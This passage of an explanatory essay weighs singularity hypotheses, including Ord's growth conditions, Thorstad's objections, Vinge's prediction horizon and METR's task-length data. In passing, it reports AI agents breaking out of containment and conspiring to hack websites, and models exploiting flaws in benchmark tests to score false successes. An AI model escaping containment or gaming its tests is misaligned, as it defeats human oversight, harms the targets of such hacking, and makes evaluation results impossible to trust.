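- **The boundlessness condition:** the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Both conditions must hold. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ⅓ and so on fail the first because their total length is infinite, so the level stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01, all the rounds fit within about 101 times the length of the first, and the level becomes infinite by the end of that time even if the gains are only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

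The generation time, or length of a round, must therefore fall rapidly towards zero. A falling doubling time isn't enough, because it can also result from larger gains per round. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. After a year of this pattern, the system would be at about 310 times its starting level, but it would never reach infinity.

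Generation times in AI range from decades, for a new way of printing chips, to months for training a model and seconds for changing the software around a finished model. Ord doubts that the quickest loops could cause an explosion alone. A model that keeps rewriting the software around itself would soon run out of improvements unless the model also changed. He finds it plausible that growth would go through several phases:

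1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach a minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Improvements run out and the curve levels off.

If each round of self-improvement doubles a system's ability and the length of a round falls from a year to a month, growth rises from twofold to about 4,000-fold a year. It stays at that rate until the system approaches a ceiling. A lack of training data or the limits of neural networks might impose a ceiling long before the system reached the limits of intelligence itself.

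Ord's analysis also shows that measurements can't determine whether an explosion will happen, because both conditions concern the whole future course of the process, and poor growth in one stretch can be followed by much faster growth later. A measured return above 1 is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he thought self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still found one credible. He also warns that progress could be dangerously fast without an explosion. For example, if AI simply made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of change.

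### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines could approach the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence. His example of such acceleration is a model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

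Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Machines would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject itself.

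In models such as Forethought's, progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers rises fast enough. Thorstad's own semiconductor figure illustrates this. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, and keeping up that pace took roughly 18 times as much research effort, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of output, far above the threshold of 1. This is close to the figure Davidson and colleagues give for computing power per dollar.

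They add that the return would be lower if one counted only thinking and not equipment, and that it would probably fall as chips approach physical limits. Drug research has had much worse returns, and nobody knows which field AI research will resemble over many orders of magnitude. So Thorstad is right that past returns don't guarantee future ones, but diminishing research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion.

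The second objection is that bottlenecks limit a self-improving system, as they limit an economy. Speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole at most ten times faster. Making hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

In a full-stack explosion, Davidson and colleagues expect advances from the faster loops to shorten the delays in the slower ones. A software explosion needs no new factories, but software research still depends on training runs and experiments, so it has bottlenecks too. Thorstad's point fits well with Ord's minimum generation time and counts strongly against infinite growth, but much less against very rapid growth, because a tenfold increase in speed is already enormous. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*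 that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade without any software feedback loop, if it can meaningfully replace human researchers.

On physical limits, Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that shrinking them further gets harder and costs more. Davidson and colleagues partly agree, expecting only about a hundredfold improvement from current chip technology and about a millionfold from any technology that stays within Landauer's limit on the heat released by erasing bits. But they still see much room for improvement, especially in software, where they estimate a factor of about 10¹². That estimate is very uncertain because it starts from a guess about how efficiently the human brain learns.

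Another of Thorstad's objections, that intelligence grows far more slowly than computing power, seems harder to answer. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding rose roughly in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially. Ord would reply that such comparisons depend on the scale, as with chess ratings. But Davidson and colleagues also treat ability as growing far more slowly than effective compute. They equate a thousandfold increase in effective compute with one jump as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. By this measure, the full 10¹²-fold gain from software amounts to four such jumps.

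Four jumps could still change the world, but nobody has shown that they would cover a gap as large as the one between a mouse and a person. Thorstad's objections therefore leave the amplification premise unproven. He goes too far when he says that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", because the estimated returns for AI software fall on both sides of the threshold.

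### Evidence on AI speeding up AI research

Some of the feedback that Good described now exists, so researchers can look for its effects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved.

This tests whether better AI systems are already speeding up the design of their successors, as the amplification premise would lead us to expect. The test is weak because the premise concerns systems more intelligent than any person, and people were still involved in the work. For example, if AI did a fifth of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 25% faster.

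In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the company's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems were helping researchers design, tune and debug new models, and that the company released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs without people.

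His remarks concern the same premise as the October report, but they are weaker evidence because they include no measurement. Four versions of one model family, each with a different balance of speed and depth, also reveal little about the time between real generations. Both accounts may be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal while the overall pace stayed the same, just as Moore's law continued for decades only because companies kept hiring more researchers. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than release dates.

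Step 3 of Good's argument and Chalmers's condition that machines exceed people in some self-amplifying capacity both depend on how well machines do research. Part of doing research well is research taste, or judgment about which experiments are worth running. According to *TastyBench*, taste multiplies what a given amount of computing power yields.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before finalizing their scores, and the test used only judgments they were highly confident in. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans and 50% for guessing. This suggests that the model had not yet matched people at judging research. But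 a model with better judgment than the researchers would also disagree with them, so this kind of test can't show when AI has overtaken them.

Figures on algorithmic progress are relevant to the extension premise. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate by the research group Epoch that effective compute had been growing roughly tenfold a year. More computing power contributed a factor of about 4.2 and better algorithms about 3.

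These figures support the premise because they show developers improving the method as well as running it on more chips. But they don't separate AI's contribution from that of human researchers or measure the return on research effort, so they can't show which side of the threshold the software loop is on. Computing power also accounted for more than half of the growth, measured in doublings. If progress depends on large experiments, a company with millions of AI researchers could still run only as many experiments as its chips allow, and better research taste would only ease that shortage.

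## The prediction horizon: whether the future becomes unknowable

The prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, is the claim that past some point people can no longer foresee events. This differs from the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion, which could happen whether or not anyone foresaw the results. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the best-known version of the prediction horizon in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), also published as *Technological Singularity*.

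### Vinge's essay

Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman mind
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
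- biological improvements to the human intellect

He thought that improving people might be much easier than building an AI, because humans already have working minds to build on.

Vinge argued that any of these would change how progress works. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did this much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals. People would then have to discard their old models of the world, and Vinge admitted he had only analogies for what would come next.

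According to Vinge, science-fiction writers noticed the problem first. They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future, which Vinge calls an "opaque wall across the future". Their experience is weak evidence about what people can know, because a novelist has to invent particular characters and events, which is much harder than forecasting a broad outcome.

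Having to discard a model is also different from being unable to predict anything. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge said he meant a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, physicists similarly take a singularity as a hint that they may be close to a discovery. On this reading, people would need a better model after the singularity and might find one. The stronger "opaque wall" claim is that no model available to them would work.

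Neither claim requires a particular growth curve. Vinge allowed for a fast takeoff, a slow one or no singularity at all, and considered very rapid progress only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. If engineers spent two hundred years of slow, steady work building a mind far beyond their own, they would be just as uncertain about what it would do. Explosive growth can also be easy to predict. If bacteria in fresh broth double every twenty minutes, there will be eight times as many in an hour.

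### Predicting a greater intelligence

The argument for a horizon runs as follows:

1. To predict an agent's choices, one must be about as intelligent as the agent.
2. Agents more intelligent than people will shape the future.
3. People therefore can't predict that future.

The conclusion can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before:

- People can't make detailed forecasts, such as which machines a superintelligence will invent and when.
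- They can't forecast its values or aims either.
- They can't forecast anything, so every possible future looks equally likely to them.

The most formal version of the argument supports only the weakest form of the claim that the future becomes unknowable. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superhuman system's specific actions, even knowing its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which repeats the proof, adds that people might still predict such a system better than chance.

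The proof works only if the person can predict every decision. A beginner can predict a chess champion's move when only one move is legal, without being as good at chess. The proof also overlooks prediction with tools. Someone with an exact copy of a program could run it on the same inputs to see what the original would do. The person would be no smarter, although the person and the copy together would be as capable as the original. A practical drawback is that a copy on the same hardware takes as long to decide as the original.

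Matching a system's intelligence isn't enough to predict it either. The weather has no intelligence, yet long-range forecasts fail because tiny measurement errors grow. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a more basic limit called undecidability, which can make prediction impossible even with perfect knowledge of the present. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist David Wolpert has proved that in any universe there are facts its inhabitants can't learn or predict, however intelligent they are. These limits apply at all times, and people can still predict some events, such as eclipses. A prediction horizon would require foresight to become much worse at a particular point.

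### A weak player against a champion

Yudkowsky tests the first premise with chess in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). He imagines that he, someone who plays about two games a year, faces former world champion Garry Kasparov. He can't predict Kasparov's exact moves, because if he could, he would play just as well. But he can guess that Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing the king's pawn than a pawn near the edge, and that Kasparov won't allow an immediate checkmate. Most importantly, he can predict that Kasparov will win.

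Uncertainty about a chess player's moves and uncertainty about the game's result can both be measured in bits. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves and his weak opponent considers them all equally likely, the opponent lacks log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits of information about the next move. Over forty such moves, that comes to about 208 bits. If the opponent is 99.9% sure that Kasparov will win, the uncertainty about the result is only about 0.01 bits.

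Yudkowsky then imagines playing a computer that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's possible moves. At every turn, he would make the same forecast for the computer as for Kasparov. But he would easily beat the computer, because it sometimes makes terrible moves. An unexpected move by the computer is good news for him, while one by Kasparov probably means he has missed something. Someone can therefore be equally uncertain about two agents' actions and still expect opposite outcomes.

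*Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, explains that this works because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can predict that they will get there without knowing which way the friend will turn at each junction. The visitor has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. A commenter called Richard pointed out that a thermostat will likewise keep a room at 20°C, though nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on.

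The chess example refutes the idea that people can predict nothing about a more intelligent agent. It doesn't show that they can predict the agent's aims, because the rules of chess set those. Suppose Kasparov secretly tossed a coin to decide whether to win or lose. The weak player would then have one bit of uncertainty about the result, and knowing how good Kasparov is wouldn't reduce it.

Chess is a closed world. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock over the board. A superintelligence acting in the wider world would have far more options, including some that depend on undiscovered science.

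Game-playing AI provides mixed evidence on how much people can foresee. Go professionals mistook some of AlphaGo's moves for errors, according to the Future of Life Institute. They expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory early on, but AlphaGo played only to win. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, yet *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that its play mostly agreed with human theory. Someone who had forecast a superhuman player's openings from chess books would have done fairly well. But people had studied chess for centuries, and nobody has comparable experience of a superintelligence in politics or science.

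### Replies to Vinge

Most people who doubted Vinge's idea had doubted that machines could match human minds. But the commenters whose views Hanson collected in 1998 objected most often to the claim that the future would become unknowable.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an event is predictable if people have reason to consider some outcomes likelier than others. For example, Bill Clinton was very likely, but not certain, to beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election. Physics also rules out some futures. If relativity is right, a superintelligence can't send signals faster than light. People can therefore forecast some things, but physical limits still allow an enormous range of futures and reveal little about what a superintelligence would want.

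Bostrom made a similar forecast about space, expecting a superintelligence to spread in a sphere at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also challenged the claim that its aims are unknowable. He argued that people will build the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its advanced technology would then let it reshape the world to suit those values. People could therefore list the values its creators are likely to have and work out where each would lead. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because each set of values puts the future on a track towards a particular end.

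Bostrom's objection is the most direct challenge to the claim about aims, but it assumes that the builders can give a superintelligence the values they intend. He accepted that a serious mistake could give it unintended ones. If such mistakes are hard to avoid or detect, people can infer little about what the system will want from what its builders want. He also conceded that people might know its values without knowing what the resulting world would look like. For example, they might know that it wanted to maximise pleasure but be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would do so. His objection therefore doesn't show that detailed forecasts are possible.

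Bostrom added that if nobody could foresee anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. That is a good reason to examine the claim of unpredictability carefully, but not evidence that the claim is false.

In 2001 Smart rejected the claim that the future becomes incomprehensible, but he gave no reason. In later work he gives one, which is that he holds development, unlike evolution, to be predictable. If intelligence everywhere converges on denser computing, people can forecast where it is heading without knowing how it will get there. Even if Smart is right, this refutes only the claim that people can forecast nothing, because he considers most of what happens unpredictable. He also believes that surviving networks become more ethical, which would count against the claim about aims, but he doesn't present this as a finding.

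Smart and Bostrom also contradict each other. Smart expects advanced civilizations to withdraw into black-hole-like environments, while Bostrom expects superintelligence to expand across space. Both give reasons, but at least one of them is wrong, so being able to forecast what happens after the singularity doesn't show that the forecasts are reliable.

In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepts that it is hard to see past the singularity's event horizon. He argues that people can still gain real insight into the singularity, just as they can draw conclusions about the inside of a black hole without having been there. But physicists reason about black holes from equations tested elsewhere, and nobody has a tested theory of superhuman minds to extend in the same way.

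### Why humans may not be goldfish

Vinge compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Hanson objected that comprehension doesn't depend on a simple ranking by intelligence. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans can use language and reason about minds in general. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson thought the future gets gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, with no point at which it suddenly becomes unknowable.

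Damien Sullivan, another commenter, compared people to general-purpose computers that can follow any argument given enough time and memory. But a person who can eventually follow an argument may still be unable to predict it. If a machine performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, a person checking one operation a second would need about 300 million years to follow one second of its work. A summary might be enough to understand the result, but only after the machine had produced it. Hanson and Sullivan therefore have a stronger case against the claim that the future will be permanently incomprehensible than against the claim that people can't forecast it in detail.

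Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still leaned towards the strong version, but was more confident of a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than past progress. He had also come to find a less alien kind of superhuman more plausible. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human mind, and it might rely on unconscious processes to coordinate vast amounts of information, much as people rely on intuition. Humans might then understand its decisions without understanding how it reached them.

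In practice, Vinge treated the future as partly predictable. In his 1993 essay, he predicted that superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows, and might copy and merge parts of themselves. Hanson reports that when he later wrote about the economics of the singularity, Vinge praised his "spectacular insights" but added that some weirdness necessarily leaked in.

### A fixed date or a moving one

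In the mailing-list discussion that followed the comments, participants debated whether anyone could ever reach the horizon. Lorrey (1998) thought not, because people's ability to imagine the future would grow with their intelligence, so the singularity would always lie ahead. Den Otter (1998) replied that the arrival of superintelligence would be a definite event. The two positions are compatible, since Lorrey's is about how far ahead people can see and Den Otter's is about when a new kind of agent appears.

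As a simple model of how the horizon could move, suppose that people can foresee 20 years' worth of change at today's pace, and that the pace doubles every decade.

| Years from now | Pace of change | How far ahead people can see | Horizon, in years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5 years | 12.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 4.3 years | 24.3 |
| 40 | 16 | 1.2 years | 41.2 |

The horizon keeps moving to a later date, but people get steadily closer to it. If their foresight also doubled every decade, they would always see 12.5 years ahead. The distance to a moving horizon therefore depends on how fast change accelerates compared with how fast people learn. Superintelligence would arrive on a fixed date whatever the growth curve, though people might not know the date in advance.

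Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity, because their understanding would grow as events unfolded. Two of his four routes, brain–computer links and biological improvement, would put some people in that position. He still preferred "singularity" because he doubted that they would remain the same people. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which he thought too great a change to describe as an embryo passing a horizon.

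People who stay as they are can learn something too. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that AlphaZero's network encoded many human chess concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) then looked for concepts that human games lacked, and asked four top grandmasters to study positions illustrating them. All four did better afterwards. But the sample was small, practice could account for some of the improvement, and the researchers found only a subset of AlphaZero's concepts. The result still counts against the goldfish comparison, at least in chess, but the grandmasters were learning from an existing system, not predicting what a future one would discover.

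## How the predictions differ and what could tell them apart

Some observations would count against only one singularity hypothesis. In the table, "infinite progress" means growth models that reach infinity at a finite date, and the computational row covers only runaway growth in computing power.

| Hypothesis | What grows | Shape of the curve | Date | Local or global | Seen beforehand | What would count against it |
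|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Operations per second | Exponential or faster, up to physical limits | None | Global | Better hardware replaces each old kind | Hardware stops improving and no successor appears |
| Developmental | Density and efficiency of computation | Accelerates, then stops near black-hole density | Smart: some time after 2060 | Each civilization separately | Less space and energy per operation | Civilizations that visibly engineer whole galaxies |
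| Accelerating change | Technology, in practice computing per dollar | Exponential or double exponential | Kurzweil: 2045 | Global | Smooth trends over decades | Doubling times that lengthen for decades |
| Infinite progress | Population, output or knowledge | Hyperbolic | From 2026 to the 2050s | Global | Growth rate rises with size | Growth rate falls while size still rises |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines' ability to design better machines | Depends on the returns to research | Good: before 2001; recent forecasts: from 2027 | Either | AI does more of AI research, and progress speeds up | AI does all the research and progress doesn't speed up |
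| Prediction horizon | Gap between human minds and the greatest minds | Any | Vinge: 2005–2030 | Global | Forecasts fail sooner and more often | Detailed forecasts that hold up after superhuman AI arrives |
| Metasystem transition | A larger system's control over people and machines | A step | Heylighen: fairly soon | Global | People depend more on shared networks | Networks grow and people stay as independent as before |
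| Complexity disaster | Output of closely connected systems | Hyperbolic stretches, each ending in a crisis | None | Either | Crises or innovations at shorter intervals | Growth slows without a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Knowledge or complexity | Logistic | Modis: about now | Global | Milestones stop getting closer together | Milestones keep getting closer long after the predicted peak |

Many early signs fit several rows. Believers in accelerating change expect computing to get cheaper every year, but an intelligence explosion or a civilization's move towards black-hole density could also begin with cheaper computing. The last column separates the rows better. If computing stopped getting cheaper, Kurzweil's smooth curves would end, but engineers might still build a superhuman mind slowly on the hardware they had.

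A sudden arrival of superhuman machines wouldn't show which hypothesis is right either. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. If the least and most able adults score 95 and 100 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain 5 points a year, the machines take 19 years to reach the least able adult and one more year to reach the most able. People who notice differences only near their own level would think they had seen an explosion, even though the rate never changed.

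Vinge predicted that as a singularity approached, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. If no singularity was coming, he expected hardware performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Instead, transistor counts kept rising for two more decades, and software now does much of the detailed work of chip design. This is fairly weak evidence for a singularity, since Modis's forecast of a peak around now also allows growth up to the 2020s.

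In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls the warning signs that he and many sceptical colleagues would have asked for twenty years earlier: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving Millennium Prize problems. He points out that all of this has now happened, and objects to people who respond by choosing a new sign to wait for. These events refute the view that machines could never do such things. They are little evidence about which law growth follows, because a steady exponential also passes every fixed milestone eventually.

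### Three invented indices

Suppose researchers track AI with an index that starts at 1 and could follow any of three smooth curves:

- **Steady:** the index doubles every 12 months.
- **Quickening:** the doublings take 12, 9, 6.75, 5.06 months and so on, each three-quarters as long as the one before. They add up to 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months.
- **Slowing:** the doublings take 12, 16, 21.3, 28.4 months and so on, each a third longer than the one before. Their sum has no limit.

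| Months | Steady | Quickening | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 36 | 8 | 28 | 5.3 |
| 42 | 11 | 150 | 6.4 |
| 47 | 15 | 11,000 | 7.5 |
| 48 | 16 | infinite | 7.7 |

If any measurement may be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, a true value of 4 could be measured as anything from 2.7 to 6. A single measurement is then certain to distinguish two curves only when they differ by a factor of more than 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The quickening curve gets that far above the steady one after about 32 months, when it has doubled nearly four times and two-thirds of the time until it reaches infinity has passed. The slowing curve takes about 51 months to fall that far below the steady one, and has doubled three times by then.

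This assumes the observer already knows the starting value and the length of the first doubling. An observer who has to estimate both can fit a steeper exponential to the quickening data, slightly too high in the middle and too low at the ends. In the worst case, some exponential still fits until the index has doubled more than eight times, when the quickening curve is about four months from infinity. Ruling out an exponential for the slowing curve also takes more than eight doublings, or about thirty years. Random errors partly cancel over many measurements, so a real observer would usually need fewer doublings, but an error that pushes all the recent scores in the same direction doesn't cancel.

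Changing the index can change the answer even with perfect data. Suppose the researchers instead award one point for each doubling. The steady index then reaches 1, 2, 4 and 8 points after 12, 24, 48 and 96 months, so its doubling times are 12, 24 and 48 months and it appears to be slowing down. The quickening index reaches the same scores after 12, 21, 32.8 and 43.2 months. Its doubling times are 9, 11.8 and 10.4 months, which look roughly constant, although by then it is less than five months from reaching infinity.

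### Forecasts with dates

The dated forecasts are for different events, though they should be easier to check than curves. Von Foerster predicted an infinite population in November 2026, which has passed, and Smart predicts self-aware AI around 2060.

In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge forecasts "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, while in the main text he forecasts its creation in that time. Nobody had created it by 2023, so the main text's forecast missed its central date, though its outer limit of 2030 is still ahead. The abstract's forecast is harder to judge, because if engineers build a superhuman mind in 2028 using the methods of 2023 and more computing power, a defender could argue that the means existed on time.

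Kurzweil also gives dates for two different events. He predicts human-level AI for 2029. In his 2005 book, he predicts that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. The first prediction could come true on time even if the second never does.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel's view changed largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Patel accepts that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking deep questions, but argues that AI research mostly rewards the first skill, because companies care more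 about whether a training method works than why it works.

This argument is reasonable, but success in mathematics doesn't show how fast AI research can go when chips are scarce. A computer can check a proof quickly, while researchers often need a large training run to learn whether a new method works at scale.

Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion above 50%. Erdil doubts that better software alone can sustain the feedback over many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

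If Kokotajlo's figure is 60%, an explosion before 2029 would be three times as likely on his view as on Erdil's, and no explosion would be half as likely. Either result should shift an undecided observer moderately, but it will not settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

Kokotajlo's group also forecasts a superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers working without AI. They expect it in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress.

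| Forecaster | Event | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | By 2023, at the latest 2030 | Missed 2023; 2030 still open |
| Kurzweil | AI that can do everything a person can | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Machine intelligence a billion times that of humanity | 2045 | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Open |
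| Patel, 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Open |
| Erdil, 2026 | Explosion producing AI better than any expert | 20% before 2029 | Open |
| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Open |

Patel and Erdil disagree less than their predicted dates of 2030 and 2040 suggest, because AI could match the best experts in every field well before anyone had built enough robots to do every job.

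Some shorter-term forecasts have already been graded. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo helped to write, predicted measurable advances for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%.

Other forecasters underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March the estimate for the best model was already about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By November AI had reached tasks that take a person about a working week. These errors are modest, which counts slightly against the idea that people have already reached a prediction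 horizon.

Forecasters also revise their dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of three months of new data. Since the date shifted by more than a year in one quarter, it is best read as the middle of a wide range.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

Both Cotra's forecast and Kokotajlo's revision relied on figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs to complete the task, and the model usually works several times faster.

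For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejected a logistic curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing, and noted that small changes in early data would give wildly different ceilings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then changed the set of tasks, which changed the more recent trend:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
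|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using old scores for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths were doubling every 3.6 months.

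These figures count against the view that progress has already passed its inflexion point, at least for software tasks. A single exponential since 2019 also looks too simple, because recent doublings have been faster. But 110 days is no shorter than the estimates since 2024, so the figures don't show doubling times that keep shrinking. One switch from a slower exponential to a faster one would fit the data about as well.

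The data rule out strong quickening more easily than weak quickening. If each doubling since the start of 2024 had taken three-quarters as long as the one before, starting from 196 days, the eighth would have taken about 26 days. A 5% reduction per doubling is much harder to exclude. If the first doubling took 110 days, the fifth would take about 90, a difference well within METR's margins of error. Yet infinitely many such doublings would take only 110/0.05 = 2,200 days in total, so the trend would reach infinity in about six years.

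METR's errors are larger than those in the invented example. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about 12 hours, and Cotra gives the range as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate because the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

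The doubling time is less sensitive to error than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

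Measuring progress by task length can also make steady improvement look uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If a model family steadily became able to handle harder tasks, its time horizon would rise quickly through the shorter range and then seem to slow down.

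Even an infinite horizon would not prove that intelligence had become infinite. An AI that could finish any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon because there would be no task length at which it failed half the time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to fully automated coding. It adds that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon trend should be faster than exponential, which leads to vastly different forecasts.

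That dispute shows how little one result can settle. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's result for GPT-5, a reader called β-redex took it as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, while the curve reached four hours by the end of the year. The result counts against that curve, but a hyperbola that reaches infinity later would easily fit it.

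Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. The November update added some that call for judgment, including designing new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that AI still falls short of the research taste an intelligence explosion would need.

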